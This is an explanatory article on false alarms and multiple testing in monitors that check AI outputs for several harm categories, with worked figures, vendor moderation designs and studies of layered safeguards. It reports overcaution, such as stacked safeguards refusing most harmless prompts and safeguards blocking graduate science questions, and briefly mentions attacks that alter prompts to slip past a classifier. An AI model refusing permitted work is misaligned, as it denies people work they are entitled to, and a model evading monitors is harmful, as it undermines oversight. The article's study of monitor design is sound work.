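# Multiple testing and false alarms when monitoring AI outputs for several harm categories

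## What a monitor for several harm categories does

A monitor for AI outputs is software that checks what a model has written for harmful content and triggers an action when it finds any. Operators usually monitor for more than one kind of harm. A chatbot's replies might contain advice on self-harm, help with building a weapon or a stranger's home address, and these are so different that an operator generally defines each as a separate harm category with its own detector, the component that scores an output for that category. A detector can be a small classifier, a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) or a second language model with a prompt that describes the harm.

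Every detector sometimes raises a false alarm, and a monitor that raises the alarm whenever any detector fires will repeat the false alarms of all of them. Running enough tests on harmless material will produce some positive results by chance, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Their remedies limit quantities such as the family-wise error rate (the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests) or the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among all alarms).

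### One output, eight detectors

The following running example uses invented figures. An operator serves one million outputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The monitor covers the eight harm categories in the table below. The harmful outputs are split evenly among the categories, 125 in each, and none falls into more than one.

For example, a nurse asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult, and the model answers accurately and adds the number of a poisons helpline. Each of the eight detectors gives that answer a score between 0 and 1. The operator has set a threshold for each category, and a detector flags the answer if its score is at or above that threshold.

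| Harm category | Score | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice | 0.72 | 0.60 | yes |
| Weapons help | 0.08 | 0.50 | no |
| Leaked personal data | 0.02 | 0.80 | no |
| Hate speech | 0.01 | 0.70 | no |
| Harassment | 0.01 | 0.70 | no |
| Sexual content | 0.02 | 0.75 | no |
| Fraud | 0.03 | 0.65 | no |
| Malicious code | 0.01 | 0.55 | no |

The thresholds differ because a score of 0.6 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The monitor then has to combine the eight results into one alarm. The simplest way is the alarm-if-any rule, which raises the combined alarm whenever at least one detector fires. Under that rule, the nurse's answer triggers the combined alarm because one of the eight detectors flagged it.

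The operator can then block the answer, hold it for a human reviewer, or let it through and alert the staff. Some systems attach different actions to different checks, so they need an order of precedence for text that several checks flag. In the guardrails of Umbraco, a content-management system, blocking takes precedence over redacting, and redacting over warning. In this case, the operator sends the answer to a reviewer, who finds nothing wrong with it. This was a false alarm, an alarm for a harm that is absent.

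### Error rates and p-values

The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a detector flags. For a single detector, "harmless" means free of harm in its own category; for the whole monitor, it means free of harm in all eight categories. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct.

Suppose the self-harm detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. On an average day it flags 100 of the 125 outputs that contain self-harm advice, and about 10,000 of the 999,875 that don't. Its precision is therefore about 1%. This is mostly because the harm is rare, rather than because the detector is faulty. Even 1% of the harmless outputs is far more than all the harmful outputs combined.

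Monitoring can also be described as hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test may reject, in this case that an output does not contain a particular harm. With eight categories there are eight null hypotheses per output, and eight million per day. The p-value is the probability that a harmless output would score at least as high as the one observed. To estimate it for the nurse's answer, the operator could take 10,000 outputs that reviewers have confirmed as harmless and count how many score 0.72 or more on the self-harm detector. If 40 do, the p-value is about 0.004. Flagging every output with a p-value of 0.01 or less gives a false positive rate of 1% and is equivalent to setting a threshold on the score.

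In the example, an answer with a p-value of 0.004 is at least about 97% likely to be harmless, going by the score alone. Every day, about 4,000 outputs without any self-harm advice score that high, compared with at most 125 harmful ones. The p-value therefore does not mean that the answer has a 0.4% chance of being harmless.

Real detectors also vary a good deal in accuracy between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy on text for each of 13 categories, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across detection rates, where 1 is perfect). The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The evaluations date from September 2024, and part of the spread may come from how common each harm was in the test data, which also affects the score. Still, an operator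 who assumes that all the detectors are equally accurate will probably be wrong about some of them.

### Judging each output and watching the rate

The monitor described so far makes a decision about each output as it arrives. Operators also want to know whether a harm has become more common, perhaps because users are sharing a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) or because an update has weakened the model's refusals. A single output can't show this, and the per-output rule can keep working as designed while the rate of harmful outputs rises.

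If self-harm advice doubles overnight, from 125 outputs a day to 250, the detector's daily flags rise from about 10,100 to about 10,200. If outputs are independent, random variation typically moves the daily count by about 100 in either direction, so the doubling is hard to detect on any one day. Over two weeks, the doubling adds nearly 1,400 flags, while random variation typically moves the total by fewer than 400, so an operator who keeps a running total has a good chance of noticing.

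Output checking can also fail gravely without visibly changing the daily rate, as when it misses one set of working instructions for a nerve agent. The statistics differ too. Judging an output means running eight tests on it once, whereas watching a rate means checking the same count every day, with a new chance of a false alarm each time. A rate can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Providers sometimes replace the models behind their detectors, and a new detector can change the number of flags while the outputs stay the same.

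GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance, uses separate systems to block messages and to monitor the chatbot. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), guardrails (automatic checks that can stop a message) screen each user's question before the model answers, and then screen the answer. The team also runs automated live monitoring, which tracks performance continuously and passes possible safety and quality problems to people for review.

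### Different harms, or the same harm several times over

People who think the alarm-if-any rule causes too many false alarms often suggest raising the alarm only if two detectors fire. Whether this is sensible depends on what the detectors are designed to detect.

Requiring two flags before raising an alarm is a mistake when eight detectors look for eight different harms. Instructions for making a weapon should score high for weapons help and low for everything else, and the seven low scores are no evidence against the high one. In the running example, each harmful output contains exactly one harm, so a second flag can only be a false positive from another detector. If all eight detectors have a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, and their errors are independent, the chance of a false positive from at least one of the other seven is about 7%. A two-flag rule would therefore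 cut the detection rate from 80% to about 5%. It would also reduce false alarms, but only because the monitor would rarely flag anything.

Requiring detectors to agree makes sense when they all look for the same harm. For example, an operator could run two self-harm detectors, each with the rates above, and flag a text only when both fire. If their errors are independent, the false positive rate drops from 1% to 0.01% and the detection rate drops from 80% to 64%, which many operators would accept. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because two detectors for the same harm tend to make mistakes on the same texts (the nurse's question would probably trigger both).

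*VSCOUT* (2026), a process-monitoring method, uses voting to decide whether a process was out of control. It raises the alarm when any two of its four indicators fire. Two of the four are often positively correlated, so the method supplements its approximate formula for the false-alarm rate with an empirical check on data from normal operation. The software company ServiceNow says that, instead of a vote, it has a judge model recheck the highest-risk category and override the original assessment only on clear evidence of an error.

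The alarm-if-any rule can also be used with several detectors for the same thing, if the aim is to miss fewer cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests this with up to three general safety classifiers, all used to detect a shift. The best single classifier caught 46 of 49 cases, the best pair caught 48, and adding the third caught no more. The thresholds were not changed as classifiers were added, so the larger sets also had more chances to raise false alarms.

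In practice, the two kinds of detector can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's list has a category for harassment and another for harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, and the second is by definition part of the first. Flags in both are therefore hardly two separate findings, but they also aren't two judgments on the same question.

### One call or many at GOV.UK Chat

A team that wants separate verdicts on several harms has to decide whether to build separate detectors. The GOV.UK Chat team wrote down its reasoning in a decision record of 9 July 2024, *Output guardrails* (2024). Red-teamers, who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, had drawn out problematic answers that the team did not believe it could prevent by rewording the main prompt. It considered three ways of checking answers:

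- A separate call to a language model for each guardrail, possibly with different models. The team credited this with transparency and flexibility, at the price of rate limits, more tokens, more delay and higher cost.
- A single call whose prompt combines all the guardrails. This is cheaper and faster, but less transparent, and the complicated prompt might itself cause failures.
- A fine-tuned model, which promised accuracy but needed a large training set and repeated retraining.

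The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had a deadline for a live pilot and the single call had shown good accuracy in its tests, with lower cost and less delay. According to the record, the false positive rate needs particular attention in live use, because false alarms would restrict what the service could do for people. Missed harms counted as acceptable in a closed pilot, but presumably won't for long, because in May 2026 the Government Digital Service said it was opening the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app.

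The current design still uses a single call. As of April 2026, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a checker that returns either "False" with no categories or "True" with the numbers of the guardrails that the answer triggered, such as 3 and 4. DSIT's official transparency record of October 2025, *GOV.UK Chat*, confirms that an answer reaches the user only after it has passed.

This format contains no scores, so a team can't manage false alarms by moving a threshold. If guardrail 3 fires too often, the team would have to change that guardrail's wording, and if the guardrails share a prompt, the change may also affect guardrail 4.

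IBM Research instead built separate compact classifiers for explicit hate, implicit hate, social stigma and other harms, which Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (2024). Three of the classifiers ran in an internal prompting tool with more than 25,000 users, who found that the implicit-hate classifier often flagged innocuous text. Because it was a separate model, the researchers could retrain it on new data without changing the others.

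### How moderation services arrive at one flag

Many operators buy or download their detectors, in which case the supplier may already have chosen the rule for the combined alarm. OpenAI's free moderation service uses alarm-if-any. Its technical reference, *Moderations*, lists 13 categories, each with a score and a flag, and defines the overall flag as "Whether any of the below categories are flagged". In the worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. Only violence is flagged, which is enough to set the overall flag. The guide warns that a refusal can set off a flag if it discusses the harmful content, and recommends treating the results as signals for the operator's own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

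According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, Model Armor reports an overall match if at least one filter matches. One of those filters covers four kinds of content (sexually explicit material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content) and matches if at least one of them reaches the confidence level the operator has configured. A separate field reports whether all the filters ran. An auditor should check this field alongside the overall result, because "no match" from a partial run covers only the filters that ran.

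On Azure, Microsoft blocks a request when content exceeds the severity threshold in a risk category, and the error message names the category. The default threshold is medium for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. When changing it, it is safer to go by what each setting flags than by its label, because Microsoft describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting even though it flags everything from low severity upwards and so catches the most.

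Llama Guard 4, an open model that operators can run themselves, gives its overall flag before the categories rather than computing the flag from them. The prompt format in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", a list of the violated categories on the second. For the earlier Llama Guard 3, Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains that the probability of the first token serves as the score for "unsafe", to which an operator can apply a threshold. That single threshold covers all the categories. Since operators can customise the category list, they could get separate scores by running the model once per category, but this would require many calls, as in the option that GOV.UK Chat turned down.

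Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a standard product that acts on violations and a newer interface that only returns scores. The standard product, described in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, checks a response against all the policies the operator has configured. If it finds a violation, it replaces the response with a set message or masks the sensitive parts. Operators can first run it in detect mode, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends for studying false positives before they affect users. The newer interface, described in AWS's *Concepts*, returns severity or confidence scores for whichever checks the operator requests. It gives no overall flag, so the operator has to write the rule that combines the scores.

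## How alarming on any category multiplies false alarms

Under the alarm-if-any rule, a harmless output avoids an alarm only if none of the eight detectors flags it. Suppose each detector has a false positive rate of 1% on outputs that contain none of the eight harms. If the detectors err independently, meaning that a false flag from one doesn't change the probability of a false flag from another, the probability that none of them flags a harmless output is 0.99 to the eighth power, or 92.3%. The other 7.7% of harmless outputs trigger false alarms, which is about 77,000 a day in the running example with 999,000 harmless outputs a day.

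The detectors don't need to have the same rate. For detectors with false positive rates r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₖ, the false positive rate of the combined alarm under independence is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₖ)

If the detectors' false alarms aren't independent, the separate rates only give a range for the combined rate, from the largest single rate up to the sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger). The largest single rate is the minimum because the combined alarm goes off whenever the detector with that rate does. The combined rate reaches the sum only when no two detectors flag the same harmless output. Eight detectors with false alarm rates of 1% each therefore give a combined rate between 1% and 8%.

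| Detectors, each at 1% | Lowest possible rate | Rate if independent | Highest possible rate | False alarms a day if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2% | 20,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 4% | 39,000 |
| 8 | 1% | 7.7% | 8% | 77,000 |
| 13 | 1% | 12.2% | 13% | 122,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% | 182,000 |

When false alarm rates are low, independent errors are close to the worst case. The eight detectors together raise about 80,000 false flags a day. If their errors are independent, only about 2,700 harmless outputs receive more than one flag, so the flags fall on about 77,000 different outputs. Adding up the detectors' rates slightly overestimates how many harmless outputs are flagged, but it requires no assumption about how the errors are related.

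Real detectors rarely have equal false alarm rates, and one noisy detector can account for most of the total. If seven detectors have a rate of 0.1% and the eighth has 5%, the combined rate is 5.7% if their false alarms are independent. Halving the rates of the seven good detectors would lower it to 5.3%, while halving the rate of the noisy one would lower it to 3.2%.

### Do five "90% accurate" guards block 41% of legitimate traffic?

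Bhavsar, in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, warns that chaining five guards that are each 90% accurate will block 41% of legitimate traffic. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59. But Bhavsar treats 90% accuracy as a 10% false positive rate, whereas accuracy is the share of all decisions that a guard gets right, on harmful and harmless texts together.

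Guards with the same accuracy can block very different amounts of legitimate traffic when an alarm from any one of them blocks a text. On a test set in which half the texts are harmful, a guard that flags 80% of the harmful texts and none of the harmless ones is 90% accurate, and five such guards would block no legitimate traffic. A guard that flags every harmful text and 20% of the harmless ones is also 90% accurate, but five of them would block 67% of legitimate traffic if they erred independently.

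On live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, 90% accuracy does imply a false positive rate of about 10%. That accuracy would be very poor, because a guard that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in the running example. The 41% also assumes that the guards' errors are independent. Five guards, each with a 10% false positive rate, could block between 10% and 50% of legitimate traffic, depending on how much their errors overlap.

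Bhavsar recommends starting with the checks that need the least computing and calling slower models only on traffic that passes them. This saves computing, but it doesn't reduce false alarms as long as each check can block a text by itself, because a harmless text still has to pass all five. Bhavsar also recommends keeping the cumulative false positive rate below 2%, which would allow each of five independent checks a rate of about 0.4%.

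### Why false alarms land on the same outputs

Detectors for different harms often react to the same wording. If a thriller writer asks for a ransom note that mentions a pistol and the victim's street, the note could set off the detectors for weapons help, harassment and leaked personal data together. The operator would then have one false alarm, but adding up the detectors' false alarm rates would count it three times.

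For two detectors, the combined false alarm rate is the sum of their rates minus the share of harmless outputs that both flag. Two independent detectors at 1% both flag 0.01% of harmless outputs, so the combined rate is 1.99%. If their flags have a correlation of 0.3, they both flag about 0.31%, and the combined rate is 1.69%. This fairly strong correlation removes only about a seventh of the false alarms that independent detectors would produce.

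Overlap also concentrates the false alarms on certain users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of harmless outputs deal with sensitive subjects such as medicine, crime fiction or computer security. Each detector flags 16.2% of these and 0.2% of everything else, which still averages 1%. If the detectors err independently within each group, the combined alarm goes off on 5.3% of harmless outputs, compared with 7.7% when false alarms are spread evenly. But it goes off on 76% of the sensitive ones, so a nurse or a novelist might find the service close to unusable.

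Tests on real classifiers show large differences of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to tell harmless questions from harmful ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 62% of creative-writing prompts scored above one classifier's threshold for unsafe content.

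Ordinary official language can also cause false alarms. In *CivicShield*, a design for protecting government chatbots, Patil (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about "controlled substances" in connection with healthcare benefits. Patil also expects false alarms when an input filter garbles non-Latin scripts, and when an anomaly detector mistakes the unusual phrasing of non-native speakers for an attack.

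### Conversations and long answers add more tests

A conversation with ten replies gives eight detectors 80 chances to raise a false alarm. If these were independent and each had a 1% probability, 55% of harmless conversations would contain at least one false alarm. With 20 replies, the figure would be 80%.

Independence is less plausible across the replies in a conversation than across detectors, because the replies usually stay on one subject. A nurse who asks six questions about overdoses may get six false alarms, while someone planning a holiday gets none. With a combined rate of 7.7% per reply, the share of harmless ten-reply conversations with at least one false alarm could be as low as 7.7%, if the same conversations set off the alarm at every reply, or as high as 77%, if no conversation set it off more than once. An operator who suspends accounts or ends conversations after a single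 alarm therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate per conversation.

Some monitors keep a running risk score instead of judging each message separately. This can prevent them from acting on one stray flag, but the score can drift upwards in a harmless conversation. Patil gives the example of a citizen who touches on several sensitive topics over 15 or more turns while working through a long benefits application.

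False alarms can also multiply within a single answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores each token (a word or part of a word) while the model is still writing the answer. If any one score could trigger the alarm, a 500-token answer would give the probe 500 chances to flag it by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens when training the probe and use a moving average when running it, so an isolated spike has much less effect than a sustained run of high scores.

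### Why almost all the alarms are false when harm is rare

If each detector catches 90% of the outputs in its own category, instead of the 80% assumed earlier, the monitor catches about 900 of the day's 1,000 harmful outputs. It also raises about 77,000 false alarms, so the precision of the combined alarm is about 1%. A reviewer who worked through the whole queue would read about 86 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

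Precision, however, is no worse with eight detectors than with the self-harm detector alone, which already had a precision of about 1%. Going from one category to eight multiplies the false alarms by nearly eight, but it also multiplies the harm that the monitor can find by eight. The operator does end up blocking, or paying someone to read, more harmless answers.

Precision falls when the operator adds a category for a harm that almost never occurs. A ninth independent detector with a false positive rate of 1%, for a harm that occurs once a day, would add about 9,200 false alarms and at most one correct alarm each day. The operator might still want that detector if the harm were serious enough, but would be wise to give it a much lower false positive rate.

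Catching more harmful outputs would barely improve precision, which would still be only 1.3% if the monitor caught all 1,000. Meeting Bhavsar's 2% target would not be enough either, since it would leave about 20,000 false alarms a day and a precision of about 4%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the combined false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Stricter thresholds can achieve this, but the monitor would then miss more harmful outputs.

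### What happened when researchers combined safeguards

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, the gain from 46 to 48 of 49 cases caught looks less impressive once false alarms are included. Each case was a prompt that an attack had altered until it got past a main classifier. Each additional classifier raised the alarm when the gap between its score and the main classifier's was larger than the gap on 95% of clean inputs, so each would raise a false alarm on about 5% of clean inputs.

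If the classifiers are independent, the formula gives a combined false positive rate of about 9.8% for two of them and about 14.3% for three. The pair therefore caught two more attacks but would raise nearly twice as many false alarms, and the third classifier could add more false alarms without catching anything new. The gain from the pair is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, 89% to almost 100%, includes the best single classifier's 94%. The paper describes these detection rates as an upper bound, because keeping the combined false positive rate steady would require a stricter threshold for each classifier.

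Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, directly measured how often harmless requests were refused. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model, and gave it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. They also used 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring refusals of harmless requests.

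| Configuration | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Single safeguard with the most refusals | 39% | 86% |
| At least one of the seven, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Calculated for the seven if independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one of them refused 60% of the matched prompts. The independence formula gives 81%, so the refusals overlapped considerably. Some of this overlap comes from the model itself, which refused 8% of the prompts without any safeguards. Each safeguard's rate includes the model's own refusals, and the formula treats them as independent across safeguards. If every safeguard refused the same 8% of prompts and the remaining refusals were independent, the expected combined rate would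 be about 68%. On that assumption, counting the model's own refusals repeatedly accounts for more than half of the gap between 81% and 60%.

The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some of the seven safeguards do more than read a text. One is an added instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, and another sends the model several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of its responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the additional refusals to interactions between the components, including probes reading internal activations that other safeguards had already altered. The formula assumes that each component behaves the same in combination as it does alone. That was not true here, so the closeness of 81% and 83% is not evidence that the safeguards were independent.

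A monitor whose detectors only read the finished output avoids this problem, because each detector receives the same text whether or not the others are running. If any component rewrites the prompt or changes how the model generates its answer, the operator has to test the system as a whole.

The 60% and 83% figures are not forecasts for ordinary traffic, because the matched harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and at that threshold the probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts.

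Patil applied the formula to CivicShield, a seven-layer design that no one had yet deployed, and estimated the layers' false positive rates largely from published research. The highest were 3.5% for a filter that classifies the user's intent and 2.5% for the anomaly detector, while two layers had a rate of about zero. If each layer could block a request independently, the combined rate would be 7.8%. This is a modelled estimate, and its similarity to the 7.7% in the running example is a coincidence.

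Patil considers 7.8% unacceptable for a public service, so three of the layers in the design can't block a request by themselves and only add to a risk score. If 30% of their flags eventually led to a block, the combined rate would be about 2.6%. The 30% is also an assumption, and varying it between 10% and 50% gives combined rates from 1.2% to 4.0%.

A simulation of four of the layers produced a combined false positive rate of 13.8%, whereas Patil's estimates for those four imply 7.3%. The intent filter alone flagged 11.5% of harmless messages, more than three times its estimated rate, so most of the error came from the estimates and much less from the assumption of independence. Requiring a second sign of an attack before blocking lowered the simulated rate to 2.9%. That requirement makes sense here because the layers all look for attacks.

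### How often live services raise the alarm

Developers publish few figures on false alarms in live use, and those figures usually count every alarm, including correct ones. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results, which is called a shadow deployment. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of the flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries.

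This rate is very low, but it covers only one area of harm (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). If an operator had eight detectors that each flagged 0.05% of outputs, the alarm-if-any rule would flag at most 0.4%, or 4,000 outputs a day in the running example. That is about a twentieth of the 77,000 false alarms calculated above, but still four times the number of harmful outputs.

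The system reaches this rate partly because its first stage can't block anything. A probe that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe alone uses some computing time but doesn't affect the user. In a chain where every guard can block, adding a guard can only increase the number of blocked requests.

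The choice of text for setting the thresholds probably helped too. For two previous versions, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, those versions flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. The flag rate changed far less than in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, presumably because WildChat resembles live traffic much more than general instructions resemble prompts designed to look harmful.

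Monitors with a wider scope seem to trigger more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's billing guide says the checks run on every request. The safeguards follow an alarm-if-any rule, so a request that triggers a check in any of these areas goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, if the customer has set up that fallback.

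The 5% is a share of sessions and the 0.05% is a share of queries, so they are not directly comparable. If each session had ten queries, and each query was equally and independently likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of queries.

Even then, it would be unclear how many of the alarms were false. Anthropic deliberately sends most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, including harmless ones. In its September 2026 documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless biology question that the classifier is meant to catch is not a false positive, although it is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect harm. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking which definition each developer used.

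By Anthropic's definition, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. False positive rates also differ between categories, and Anthropic says on its support site that, as of September 2026, they are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier language model development. These are also the only categories in which it charges for requests it blocks before the model produces any output.

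OpenAI is less specific. It sends some requests that look like risky cybersecurity work to a different model, and its *Cyber Safety* guide says only that the company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

An average false alarm rate across all traffic can hide a very high rate for specialists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports tests of Fable 5 by Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on language models. Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had stopped, then recalculated the scores with those questions counted as failures. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards must therefore have stopped at least 37% of the questions in an ordinary science exam.

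## Choosing which error to limit and dividing the budget among categories

An operator who finds 77,000 false alarms a day too many could make every threshold stricter, but first has to decide which error rate to limit. Statisticians use three, each calculated over a family, the set of tests whose errors the operator counts together.

- The expected number of false alarms is the average number per family, also called the per-family error rate.
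- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that a family contains at least one false alarm.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms in a family. A family without alarms counts as zero.

The table below gives invented figures for two weeks at a small service and treats each day's tests as one family. The false alarms are the same in both weeks. The service produces many harmful outputs in the busy week and none in the quiet week, so every alarm in the quiet week is false.

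| Day | False alarms, both weeks | Correct alarms, busy week | False share, busy week | False share, quiet week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 48 | 4% | 100% |
| Tuesday | 1 | 49 | 2% | 100% |
| Wednesday | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% (no alarms) |
| Thursday | 3 | 47 | 6% | 100% |
| Friday | 4 | 46 | 8% | 100% |

In each week, four of the five days had at least one false alarm, so the estimated FWER is 80%, and the average is two false alarms a day. The estimated FDR, which is the average of the daily shares, is 4% in the busy week and 80% in the quiet one. An operator who allows an FDR of 5% would accept this monitor in the busy week and reject it in the quiet week, although the detectors made the same mistakes in both. The monitor would pass in both weeks if the limit were an average of three false alarms a day, and fail in both if the limit were an FWER of 10%.

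The quiet week's FDR is below 100% only because Wednesday, which had no alarms, counts as zero. Notes on multiple testing from the University of Washington also list the positive false discovery rate, which excludes families without alarms and would be 100% here.

The FWER is never higher than the expected number of false alarms, because a day with four false alarms counts once towards the FWER and four times towards the expected number. The two are almost equal when errors are rare, but they can differ widely when there are many tests. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) gives an example with 100 tests at a 5% error rate, where the FWER is 99% and the expected number of false alarms is five. The FDR is never higher than the FWER, and the two are equal when there is no real problem to detect.

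### Matching the limit to the action

If the monitor blocks answers automatically, the user loses the answer whether one detector fires or three. Extra false flags on the same answer do no further harm, so the operator should limit the FWER for each output. For a harmless output under the alarm-if-any rule, the FWER is the combined false positive rate.

A review queue is different because each alarm takes someone's time. The FDR measures what share of that time goes to harmless outputs, and some procedures keep it below a chosen level. But keeping the FDR low doesn't limit the length of the queue. A queue of 10,000 alarms with an FDR of 10% contains 1,000 false alarms and may be more than the staff can read, so an operator with a fixed number of reviewers also needs to limit the expected number of alarms.

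For an alert that wakes an engineer, the natural limit is the expected number of false alerts over a period. Suppose the monitor checks each of the eight harms every hour to see whether it has become more common. Over a 30-day month, that is 5,760 checks, so each check needs a false alarm probability of about 0.017% to keep false alerts to an average of one a month. The operator could also state this limit as an average run length, the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed.

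### Which tests belong in the family

The same detectors can pass or fail depending on which tests make up the family. In the following table, the combined alarm has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and false alarms are independent across outputs.

| Family | Harmless outputs | Expected false alarms | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One conversation | 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
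| One user's month | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| One day of the whole service | 999,000 | 999 | almost 100% |

If the operator allows a 1% probability of a false alarm per family, these detectors meet that limit when the family is a single output, barely meet it for a conversation, and exceed it for a user or a day. Reducing the FWER for a whole day to 5% would require a combined false positive rate of about one in 20 million, and with thresholds that strict, the detectors would probably miss most of the harm.

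A sensible family contains all the tests that could trigger a given decision. For blocking an answer, that means the eight tests on that answer. For suspending an account, it means every test on that user's outputs over the period the operator considers. All the tests the service runs in a day make a good family for limiting the expected number of false alarms, which determines how many reviewers the operator needs. That family rarely suits the FWER, since hardly any decision depends on whether the day had no false alarms.

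Checking one text piece by piece adds tests to the family, as with the token scores described earlier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes open classifiers that check users' prompts before a model answers them. They can split a long prompt into overlapping windows and flag the whole prompt if any window looks unsafe, so every window adds a test to the family.

*Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) argues that grouping tests into families is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like choosing a sample size. Critics of multiple-testing corrections often say that families are arbitrary because a researcher could just as well count every test in a career as one family. Frane replies that treating each test in isolation is also an extreme choice.

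That leaves some room for abuse. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) warns that strong error control is hard to achieve because scientists are free to choose the error rate, the tests and the correction method. An operator who has already seen the results could switch the family from a month of one user's outputs to a single output and report 0.1% instead of 18%. It is safer to write down the error measure, the family and the limit before testing, and an auditor should ask for that record.

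### Bare alarms and named alarms

Alarms that only mark an output as unsafe need a different guarantee from alarms that name the category. A rule has weak control of the FWER if the limit holds when the output contains none of the eight harms, and strong control if the limit holds whatever the output contains. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, a paper on clinical trials that test several treatments at once, describes strong control as a limit on the highest possible FWER.

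Suppose an output contains malicious code, but the malicious-code detector misses it and the harassment detector fires by mistake. An alarm that doesn't name a category would still be correct, because the output is harmful. Such an alarm is false only when the output contains no harm, so weak control is enough. An alarm that names harassment would be false, and it might send the output to reviewers who know nothing about code. Alarms that name a category therefore need strong control.

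A rule with weak control can still flag the wrong categories often. Suppose a strict general check fires on only 0.1% of harmless outputs. When it fires, the monitor flags every category whose detector passes a loose threshold with a 5% false positive rate. The rule therefore flags a category on at most 0.1% of harmless outputs. But when malicious code sets off the general check, each of the other seven detectors has a 5% chance of adding a false label. If their errors are independent, 30% of these outputs get at least one wrong label.

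Giving each detector its own fixed false positive rate avoids this. At 0.0125% each, the seven other detectors falsely name a category at most 0.0875% of the time. The Bonferroni correction sets rates this way, dividing the total error rate by the number of tests. Perneger, a critic of the correction, claimed that it can show only that some null hypothesis is false, not which one, like telling a doctor that some of 20 laboratory tests are abnormal without saying which. Frane calls this claim false because the correction has strong control, meaning that it limits the total error rate whichever null hypotheses are true, and so allows a conclusion about each hypothesis.

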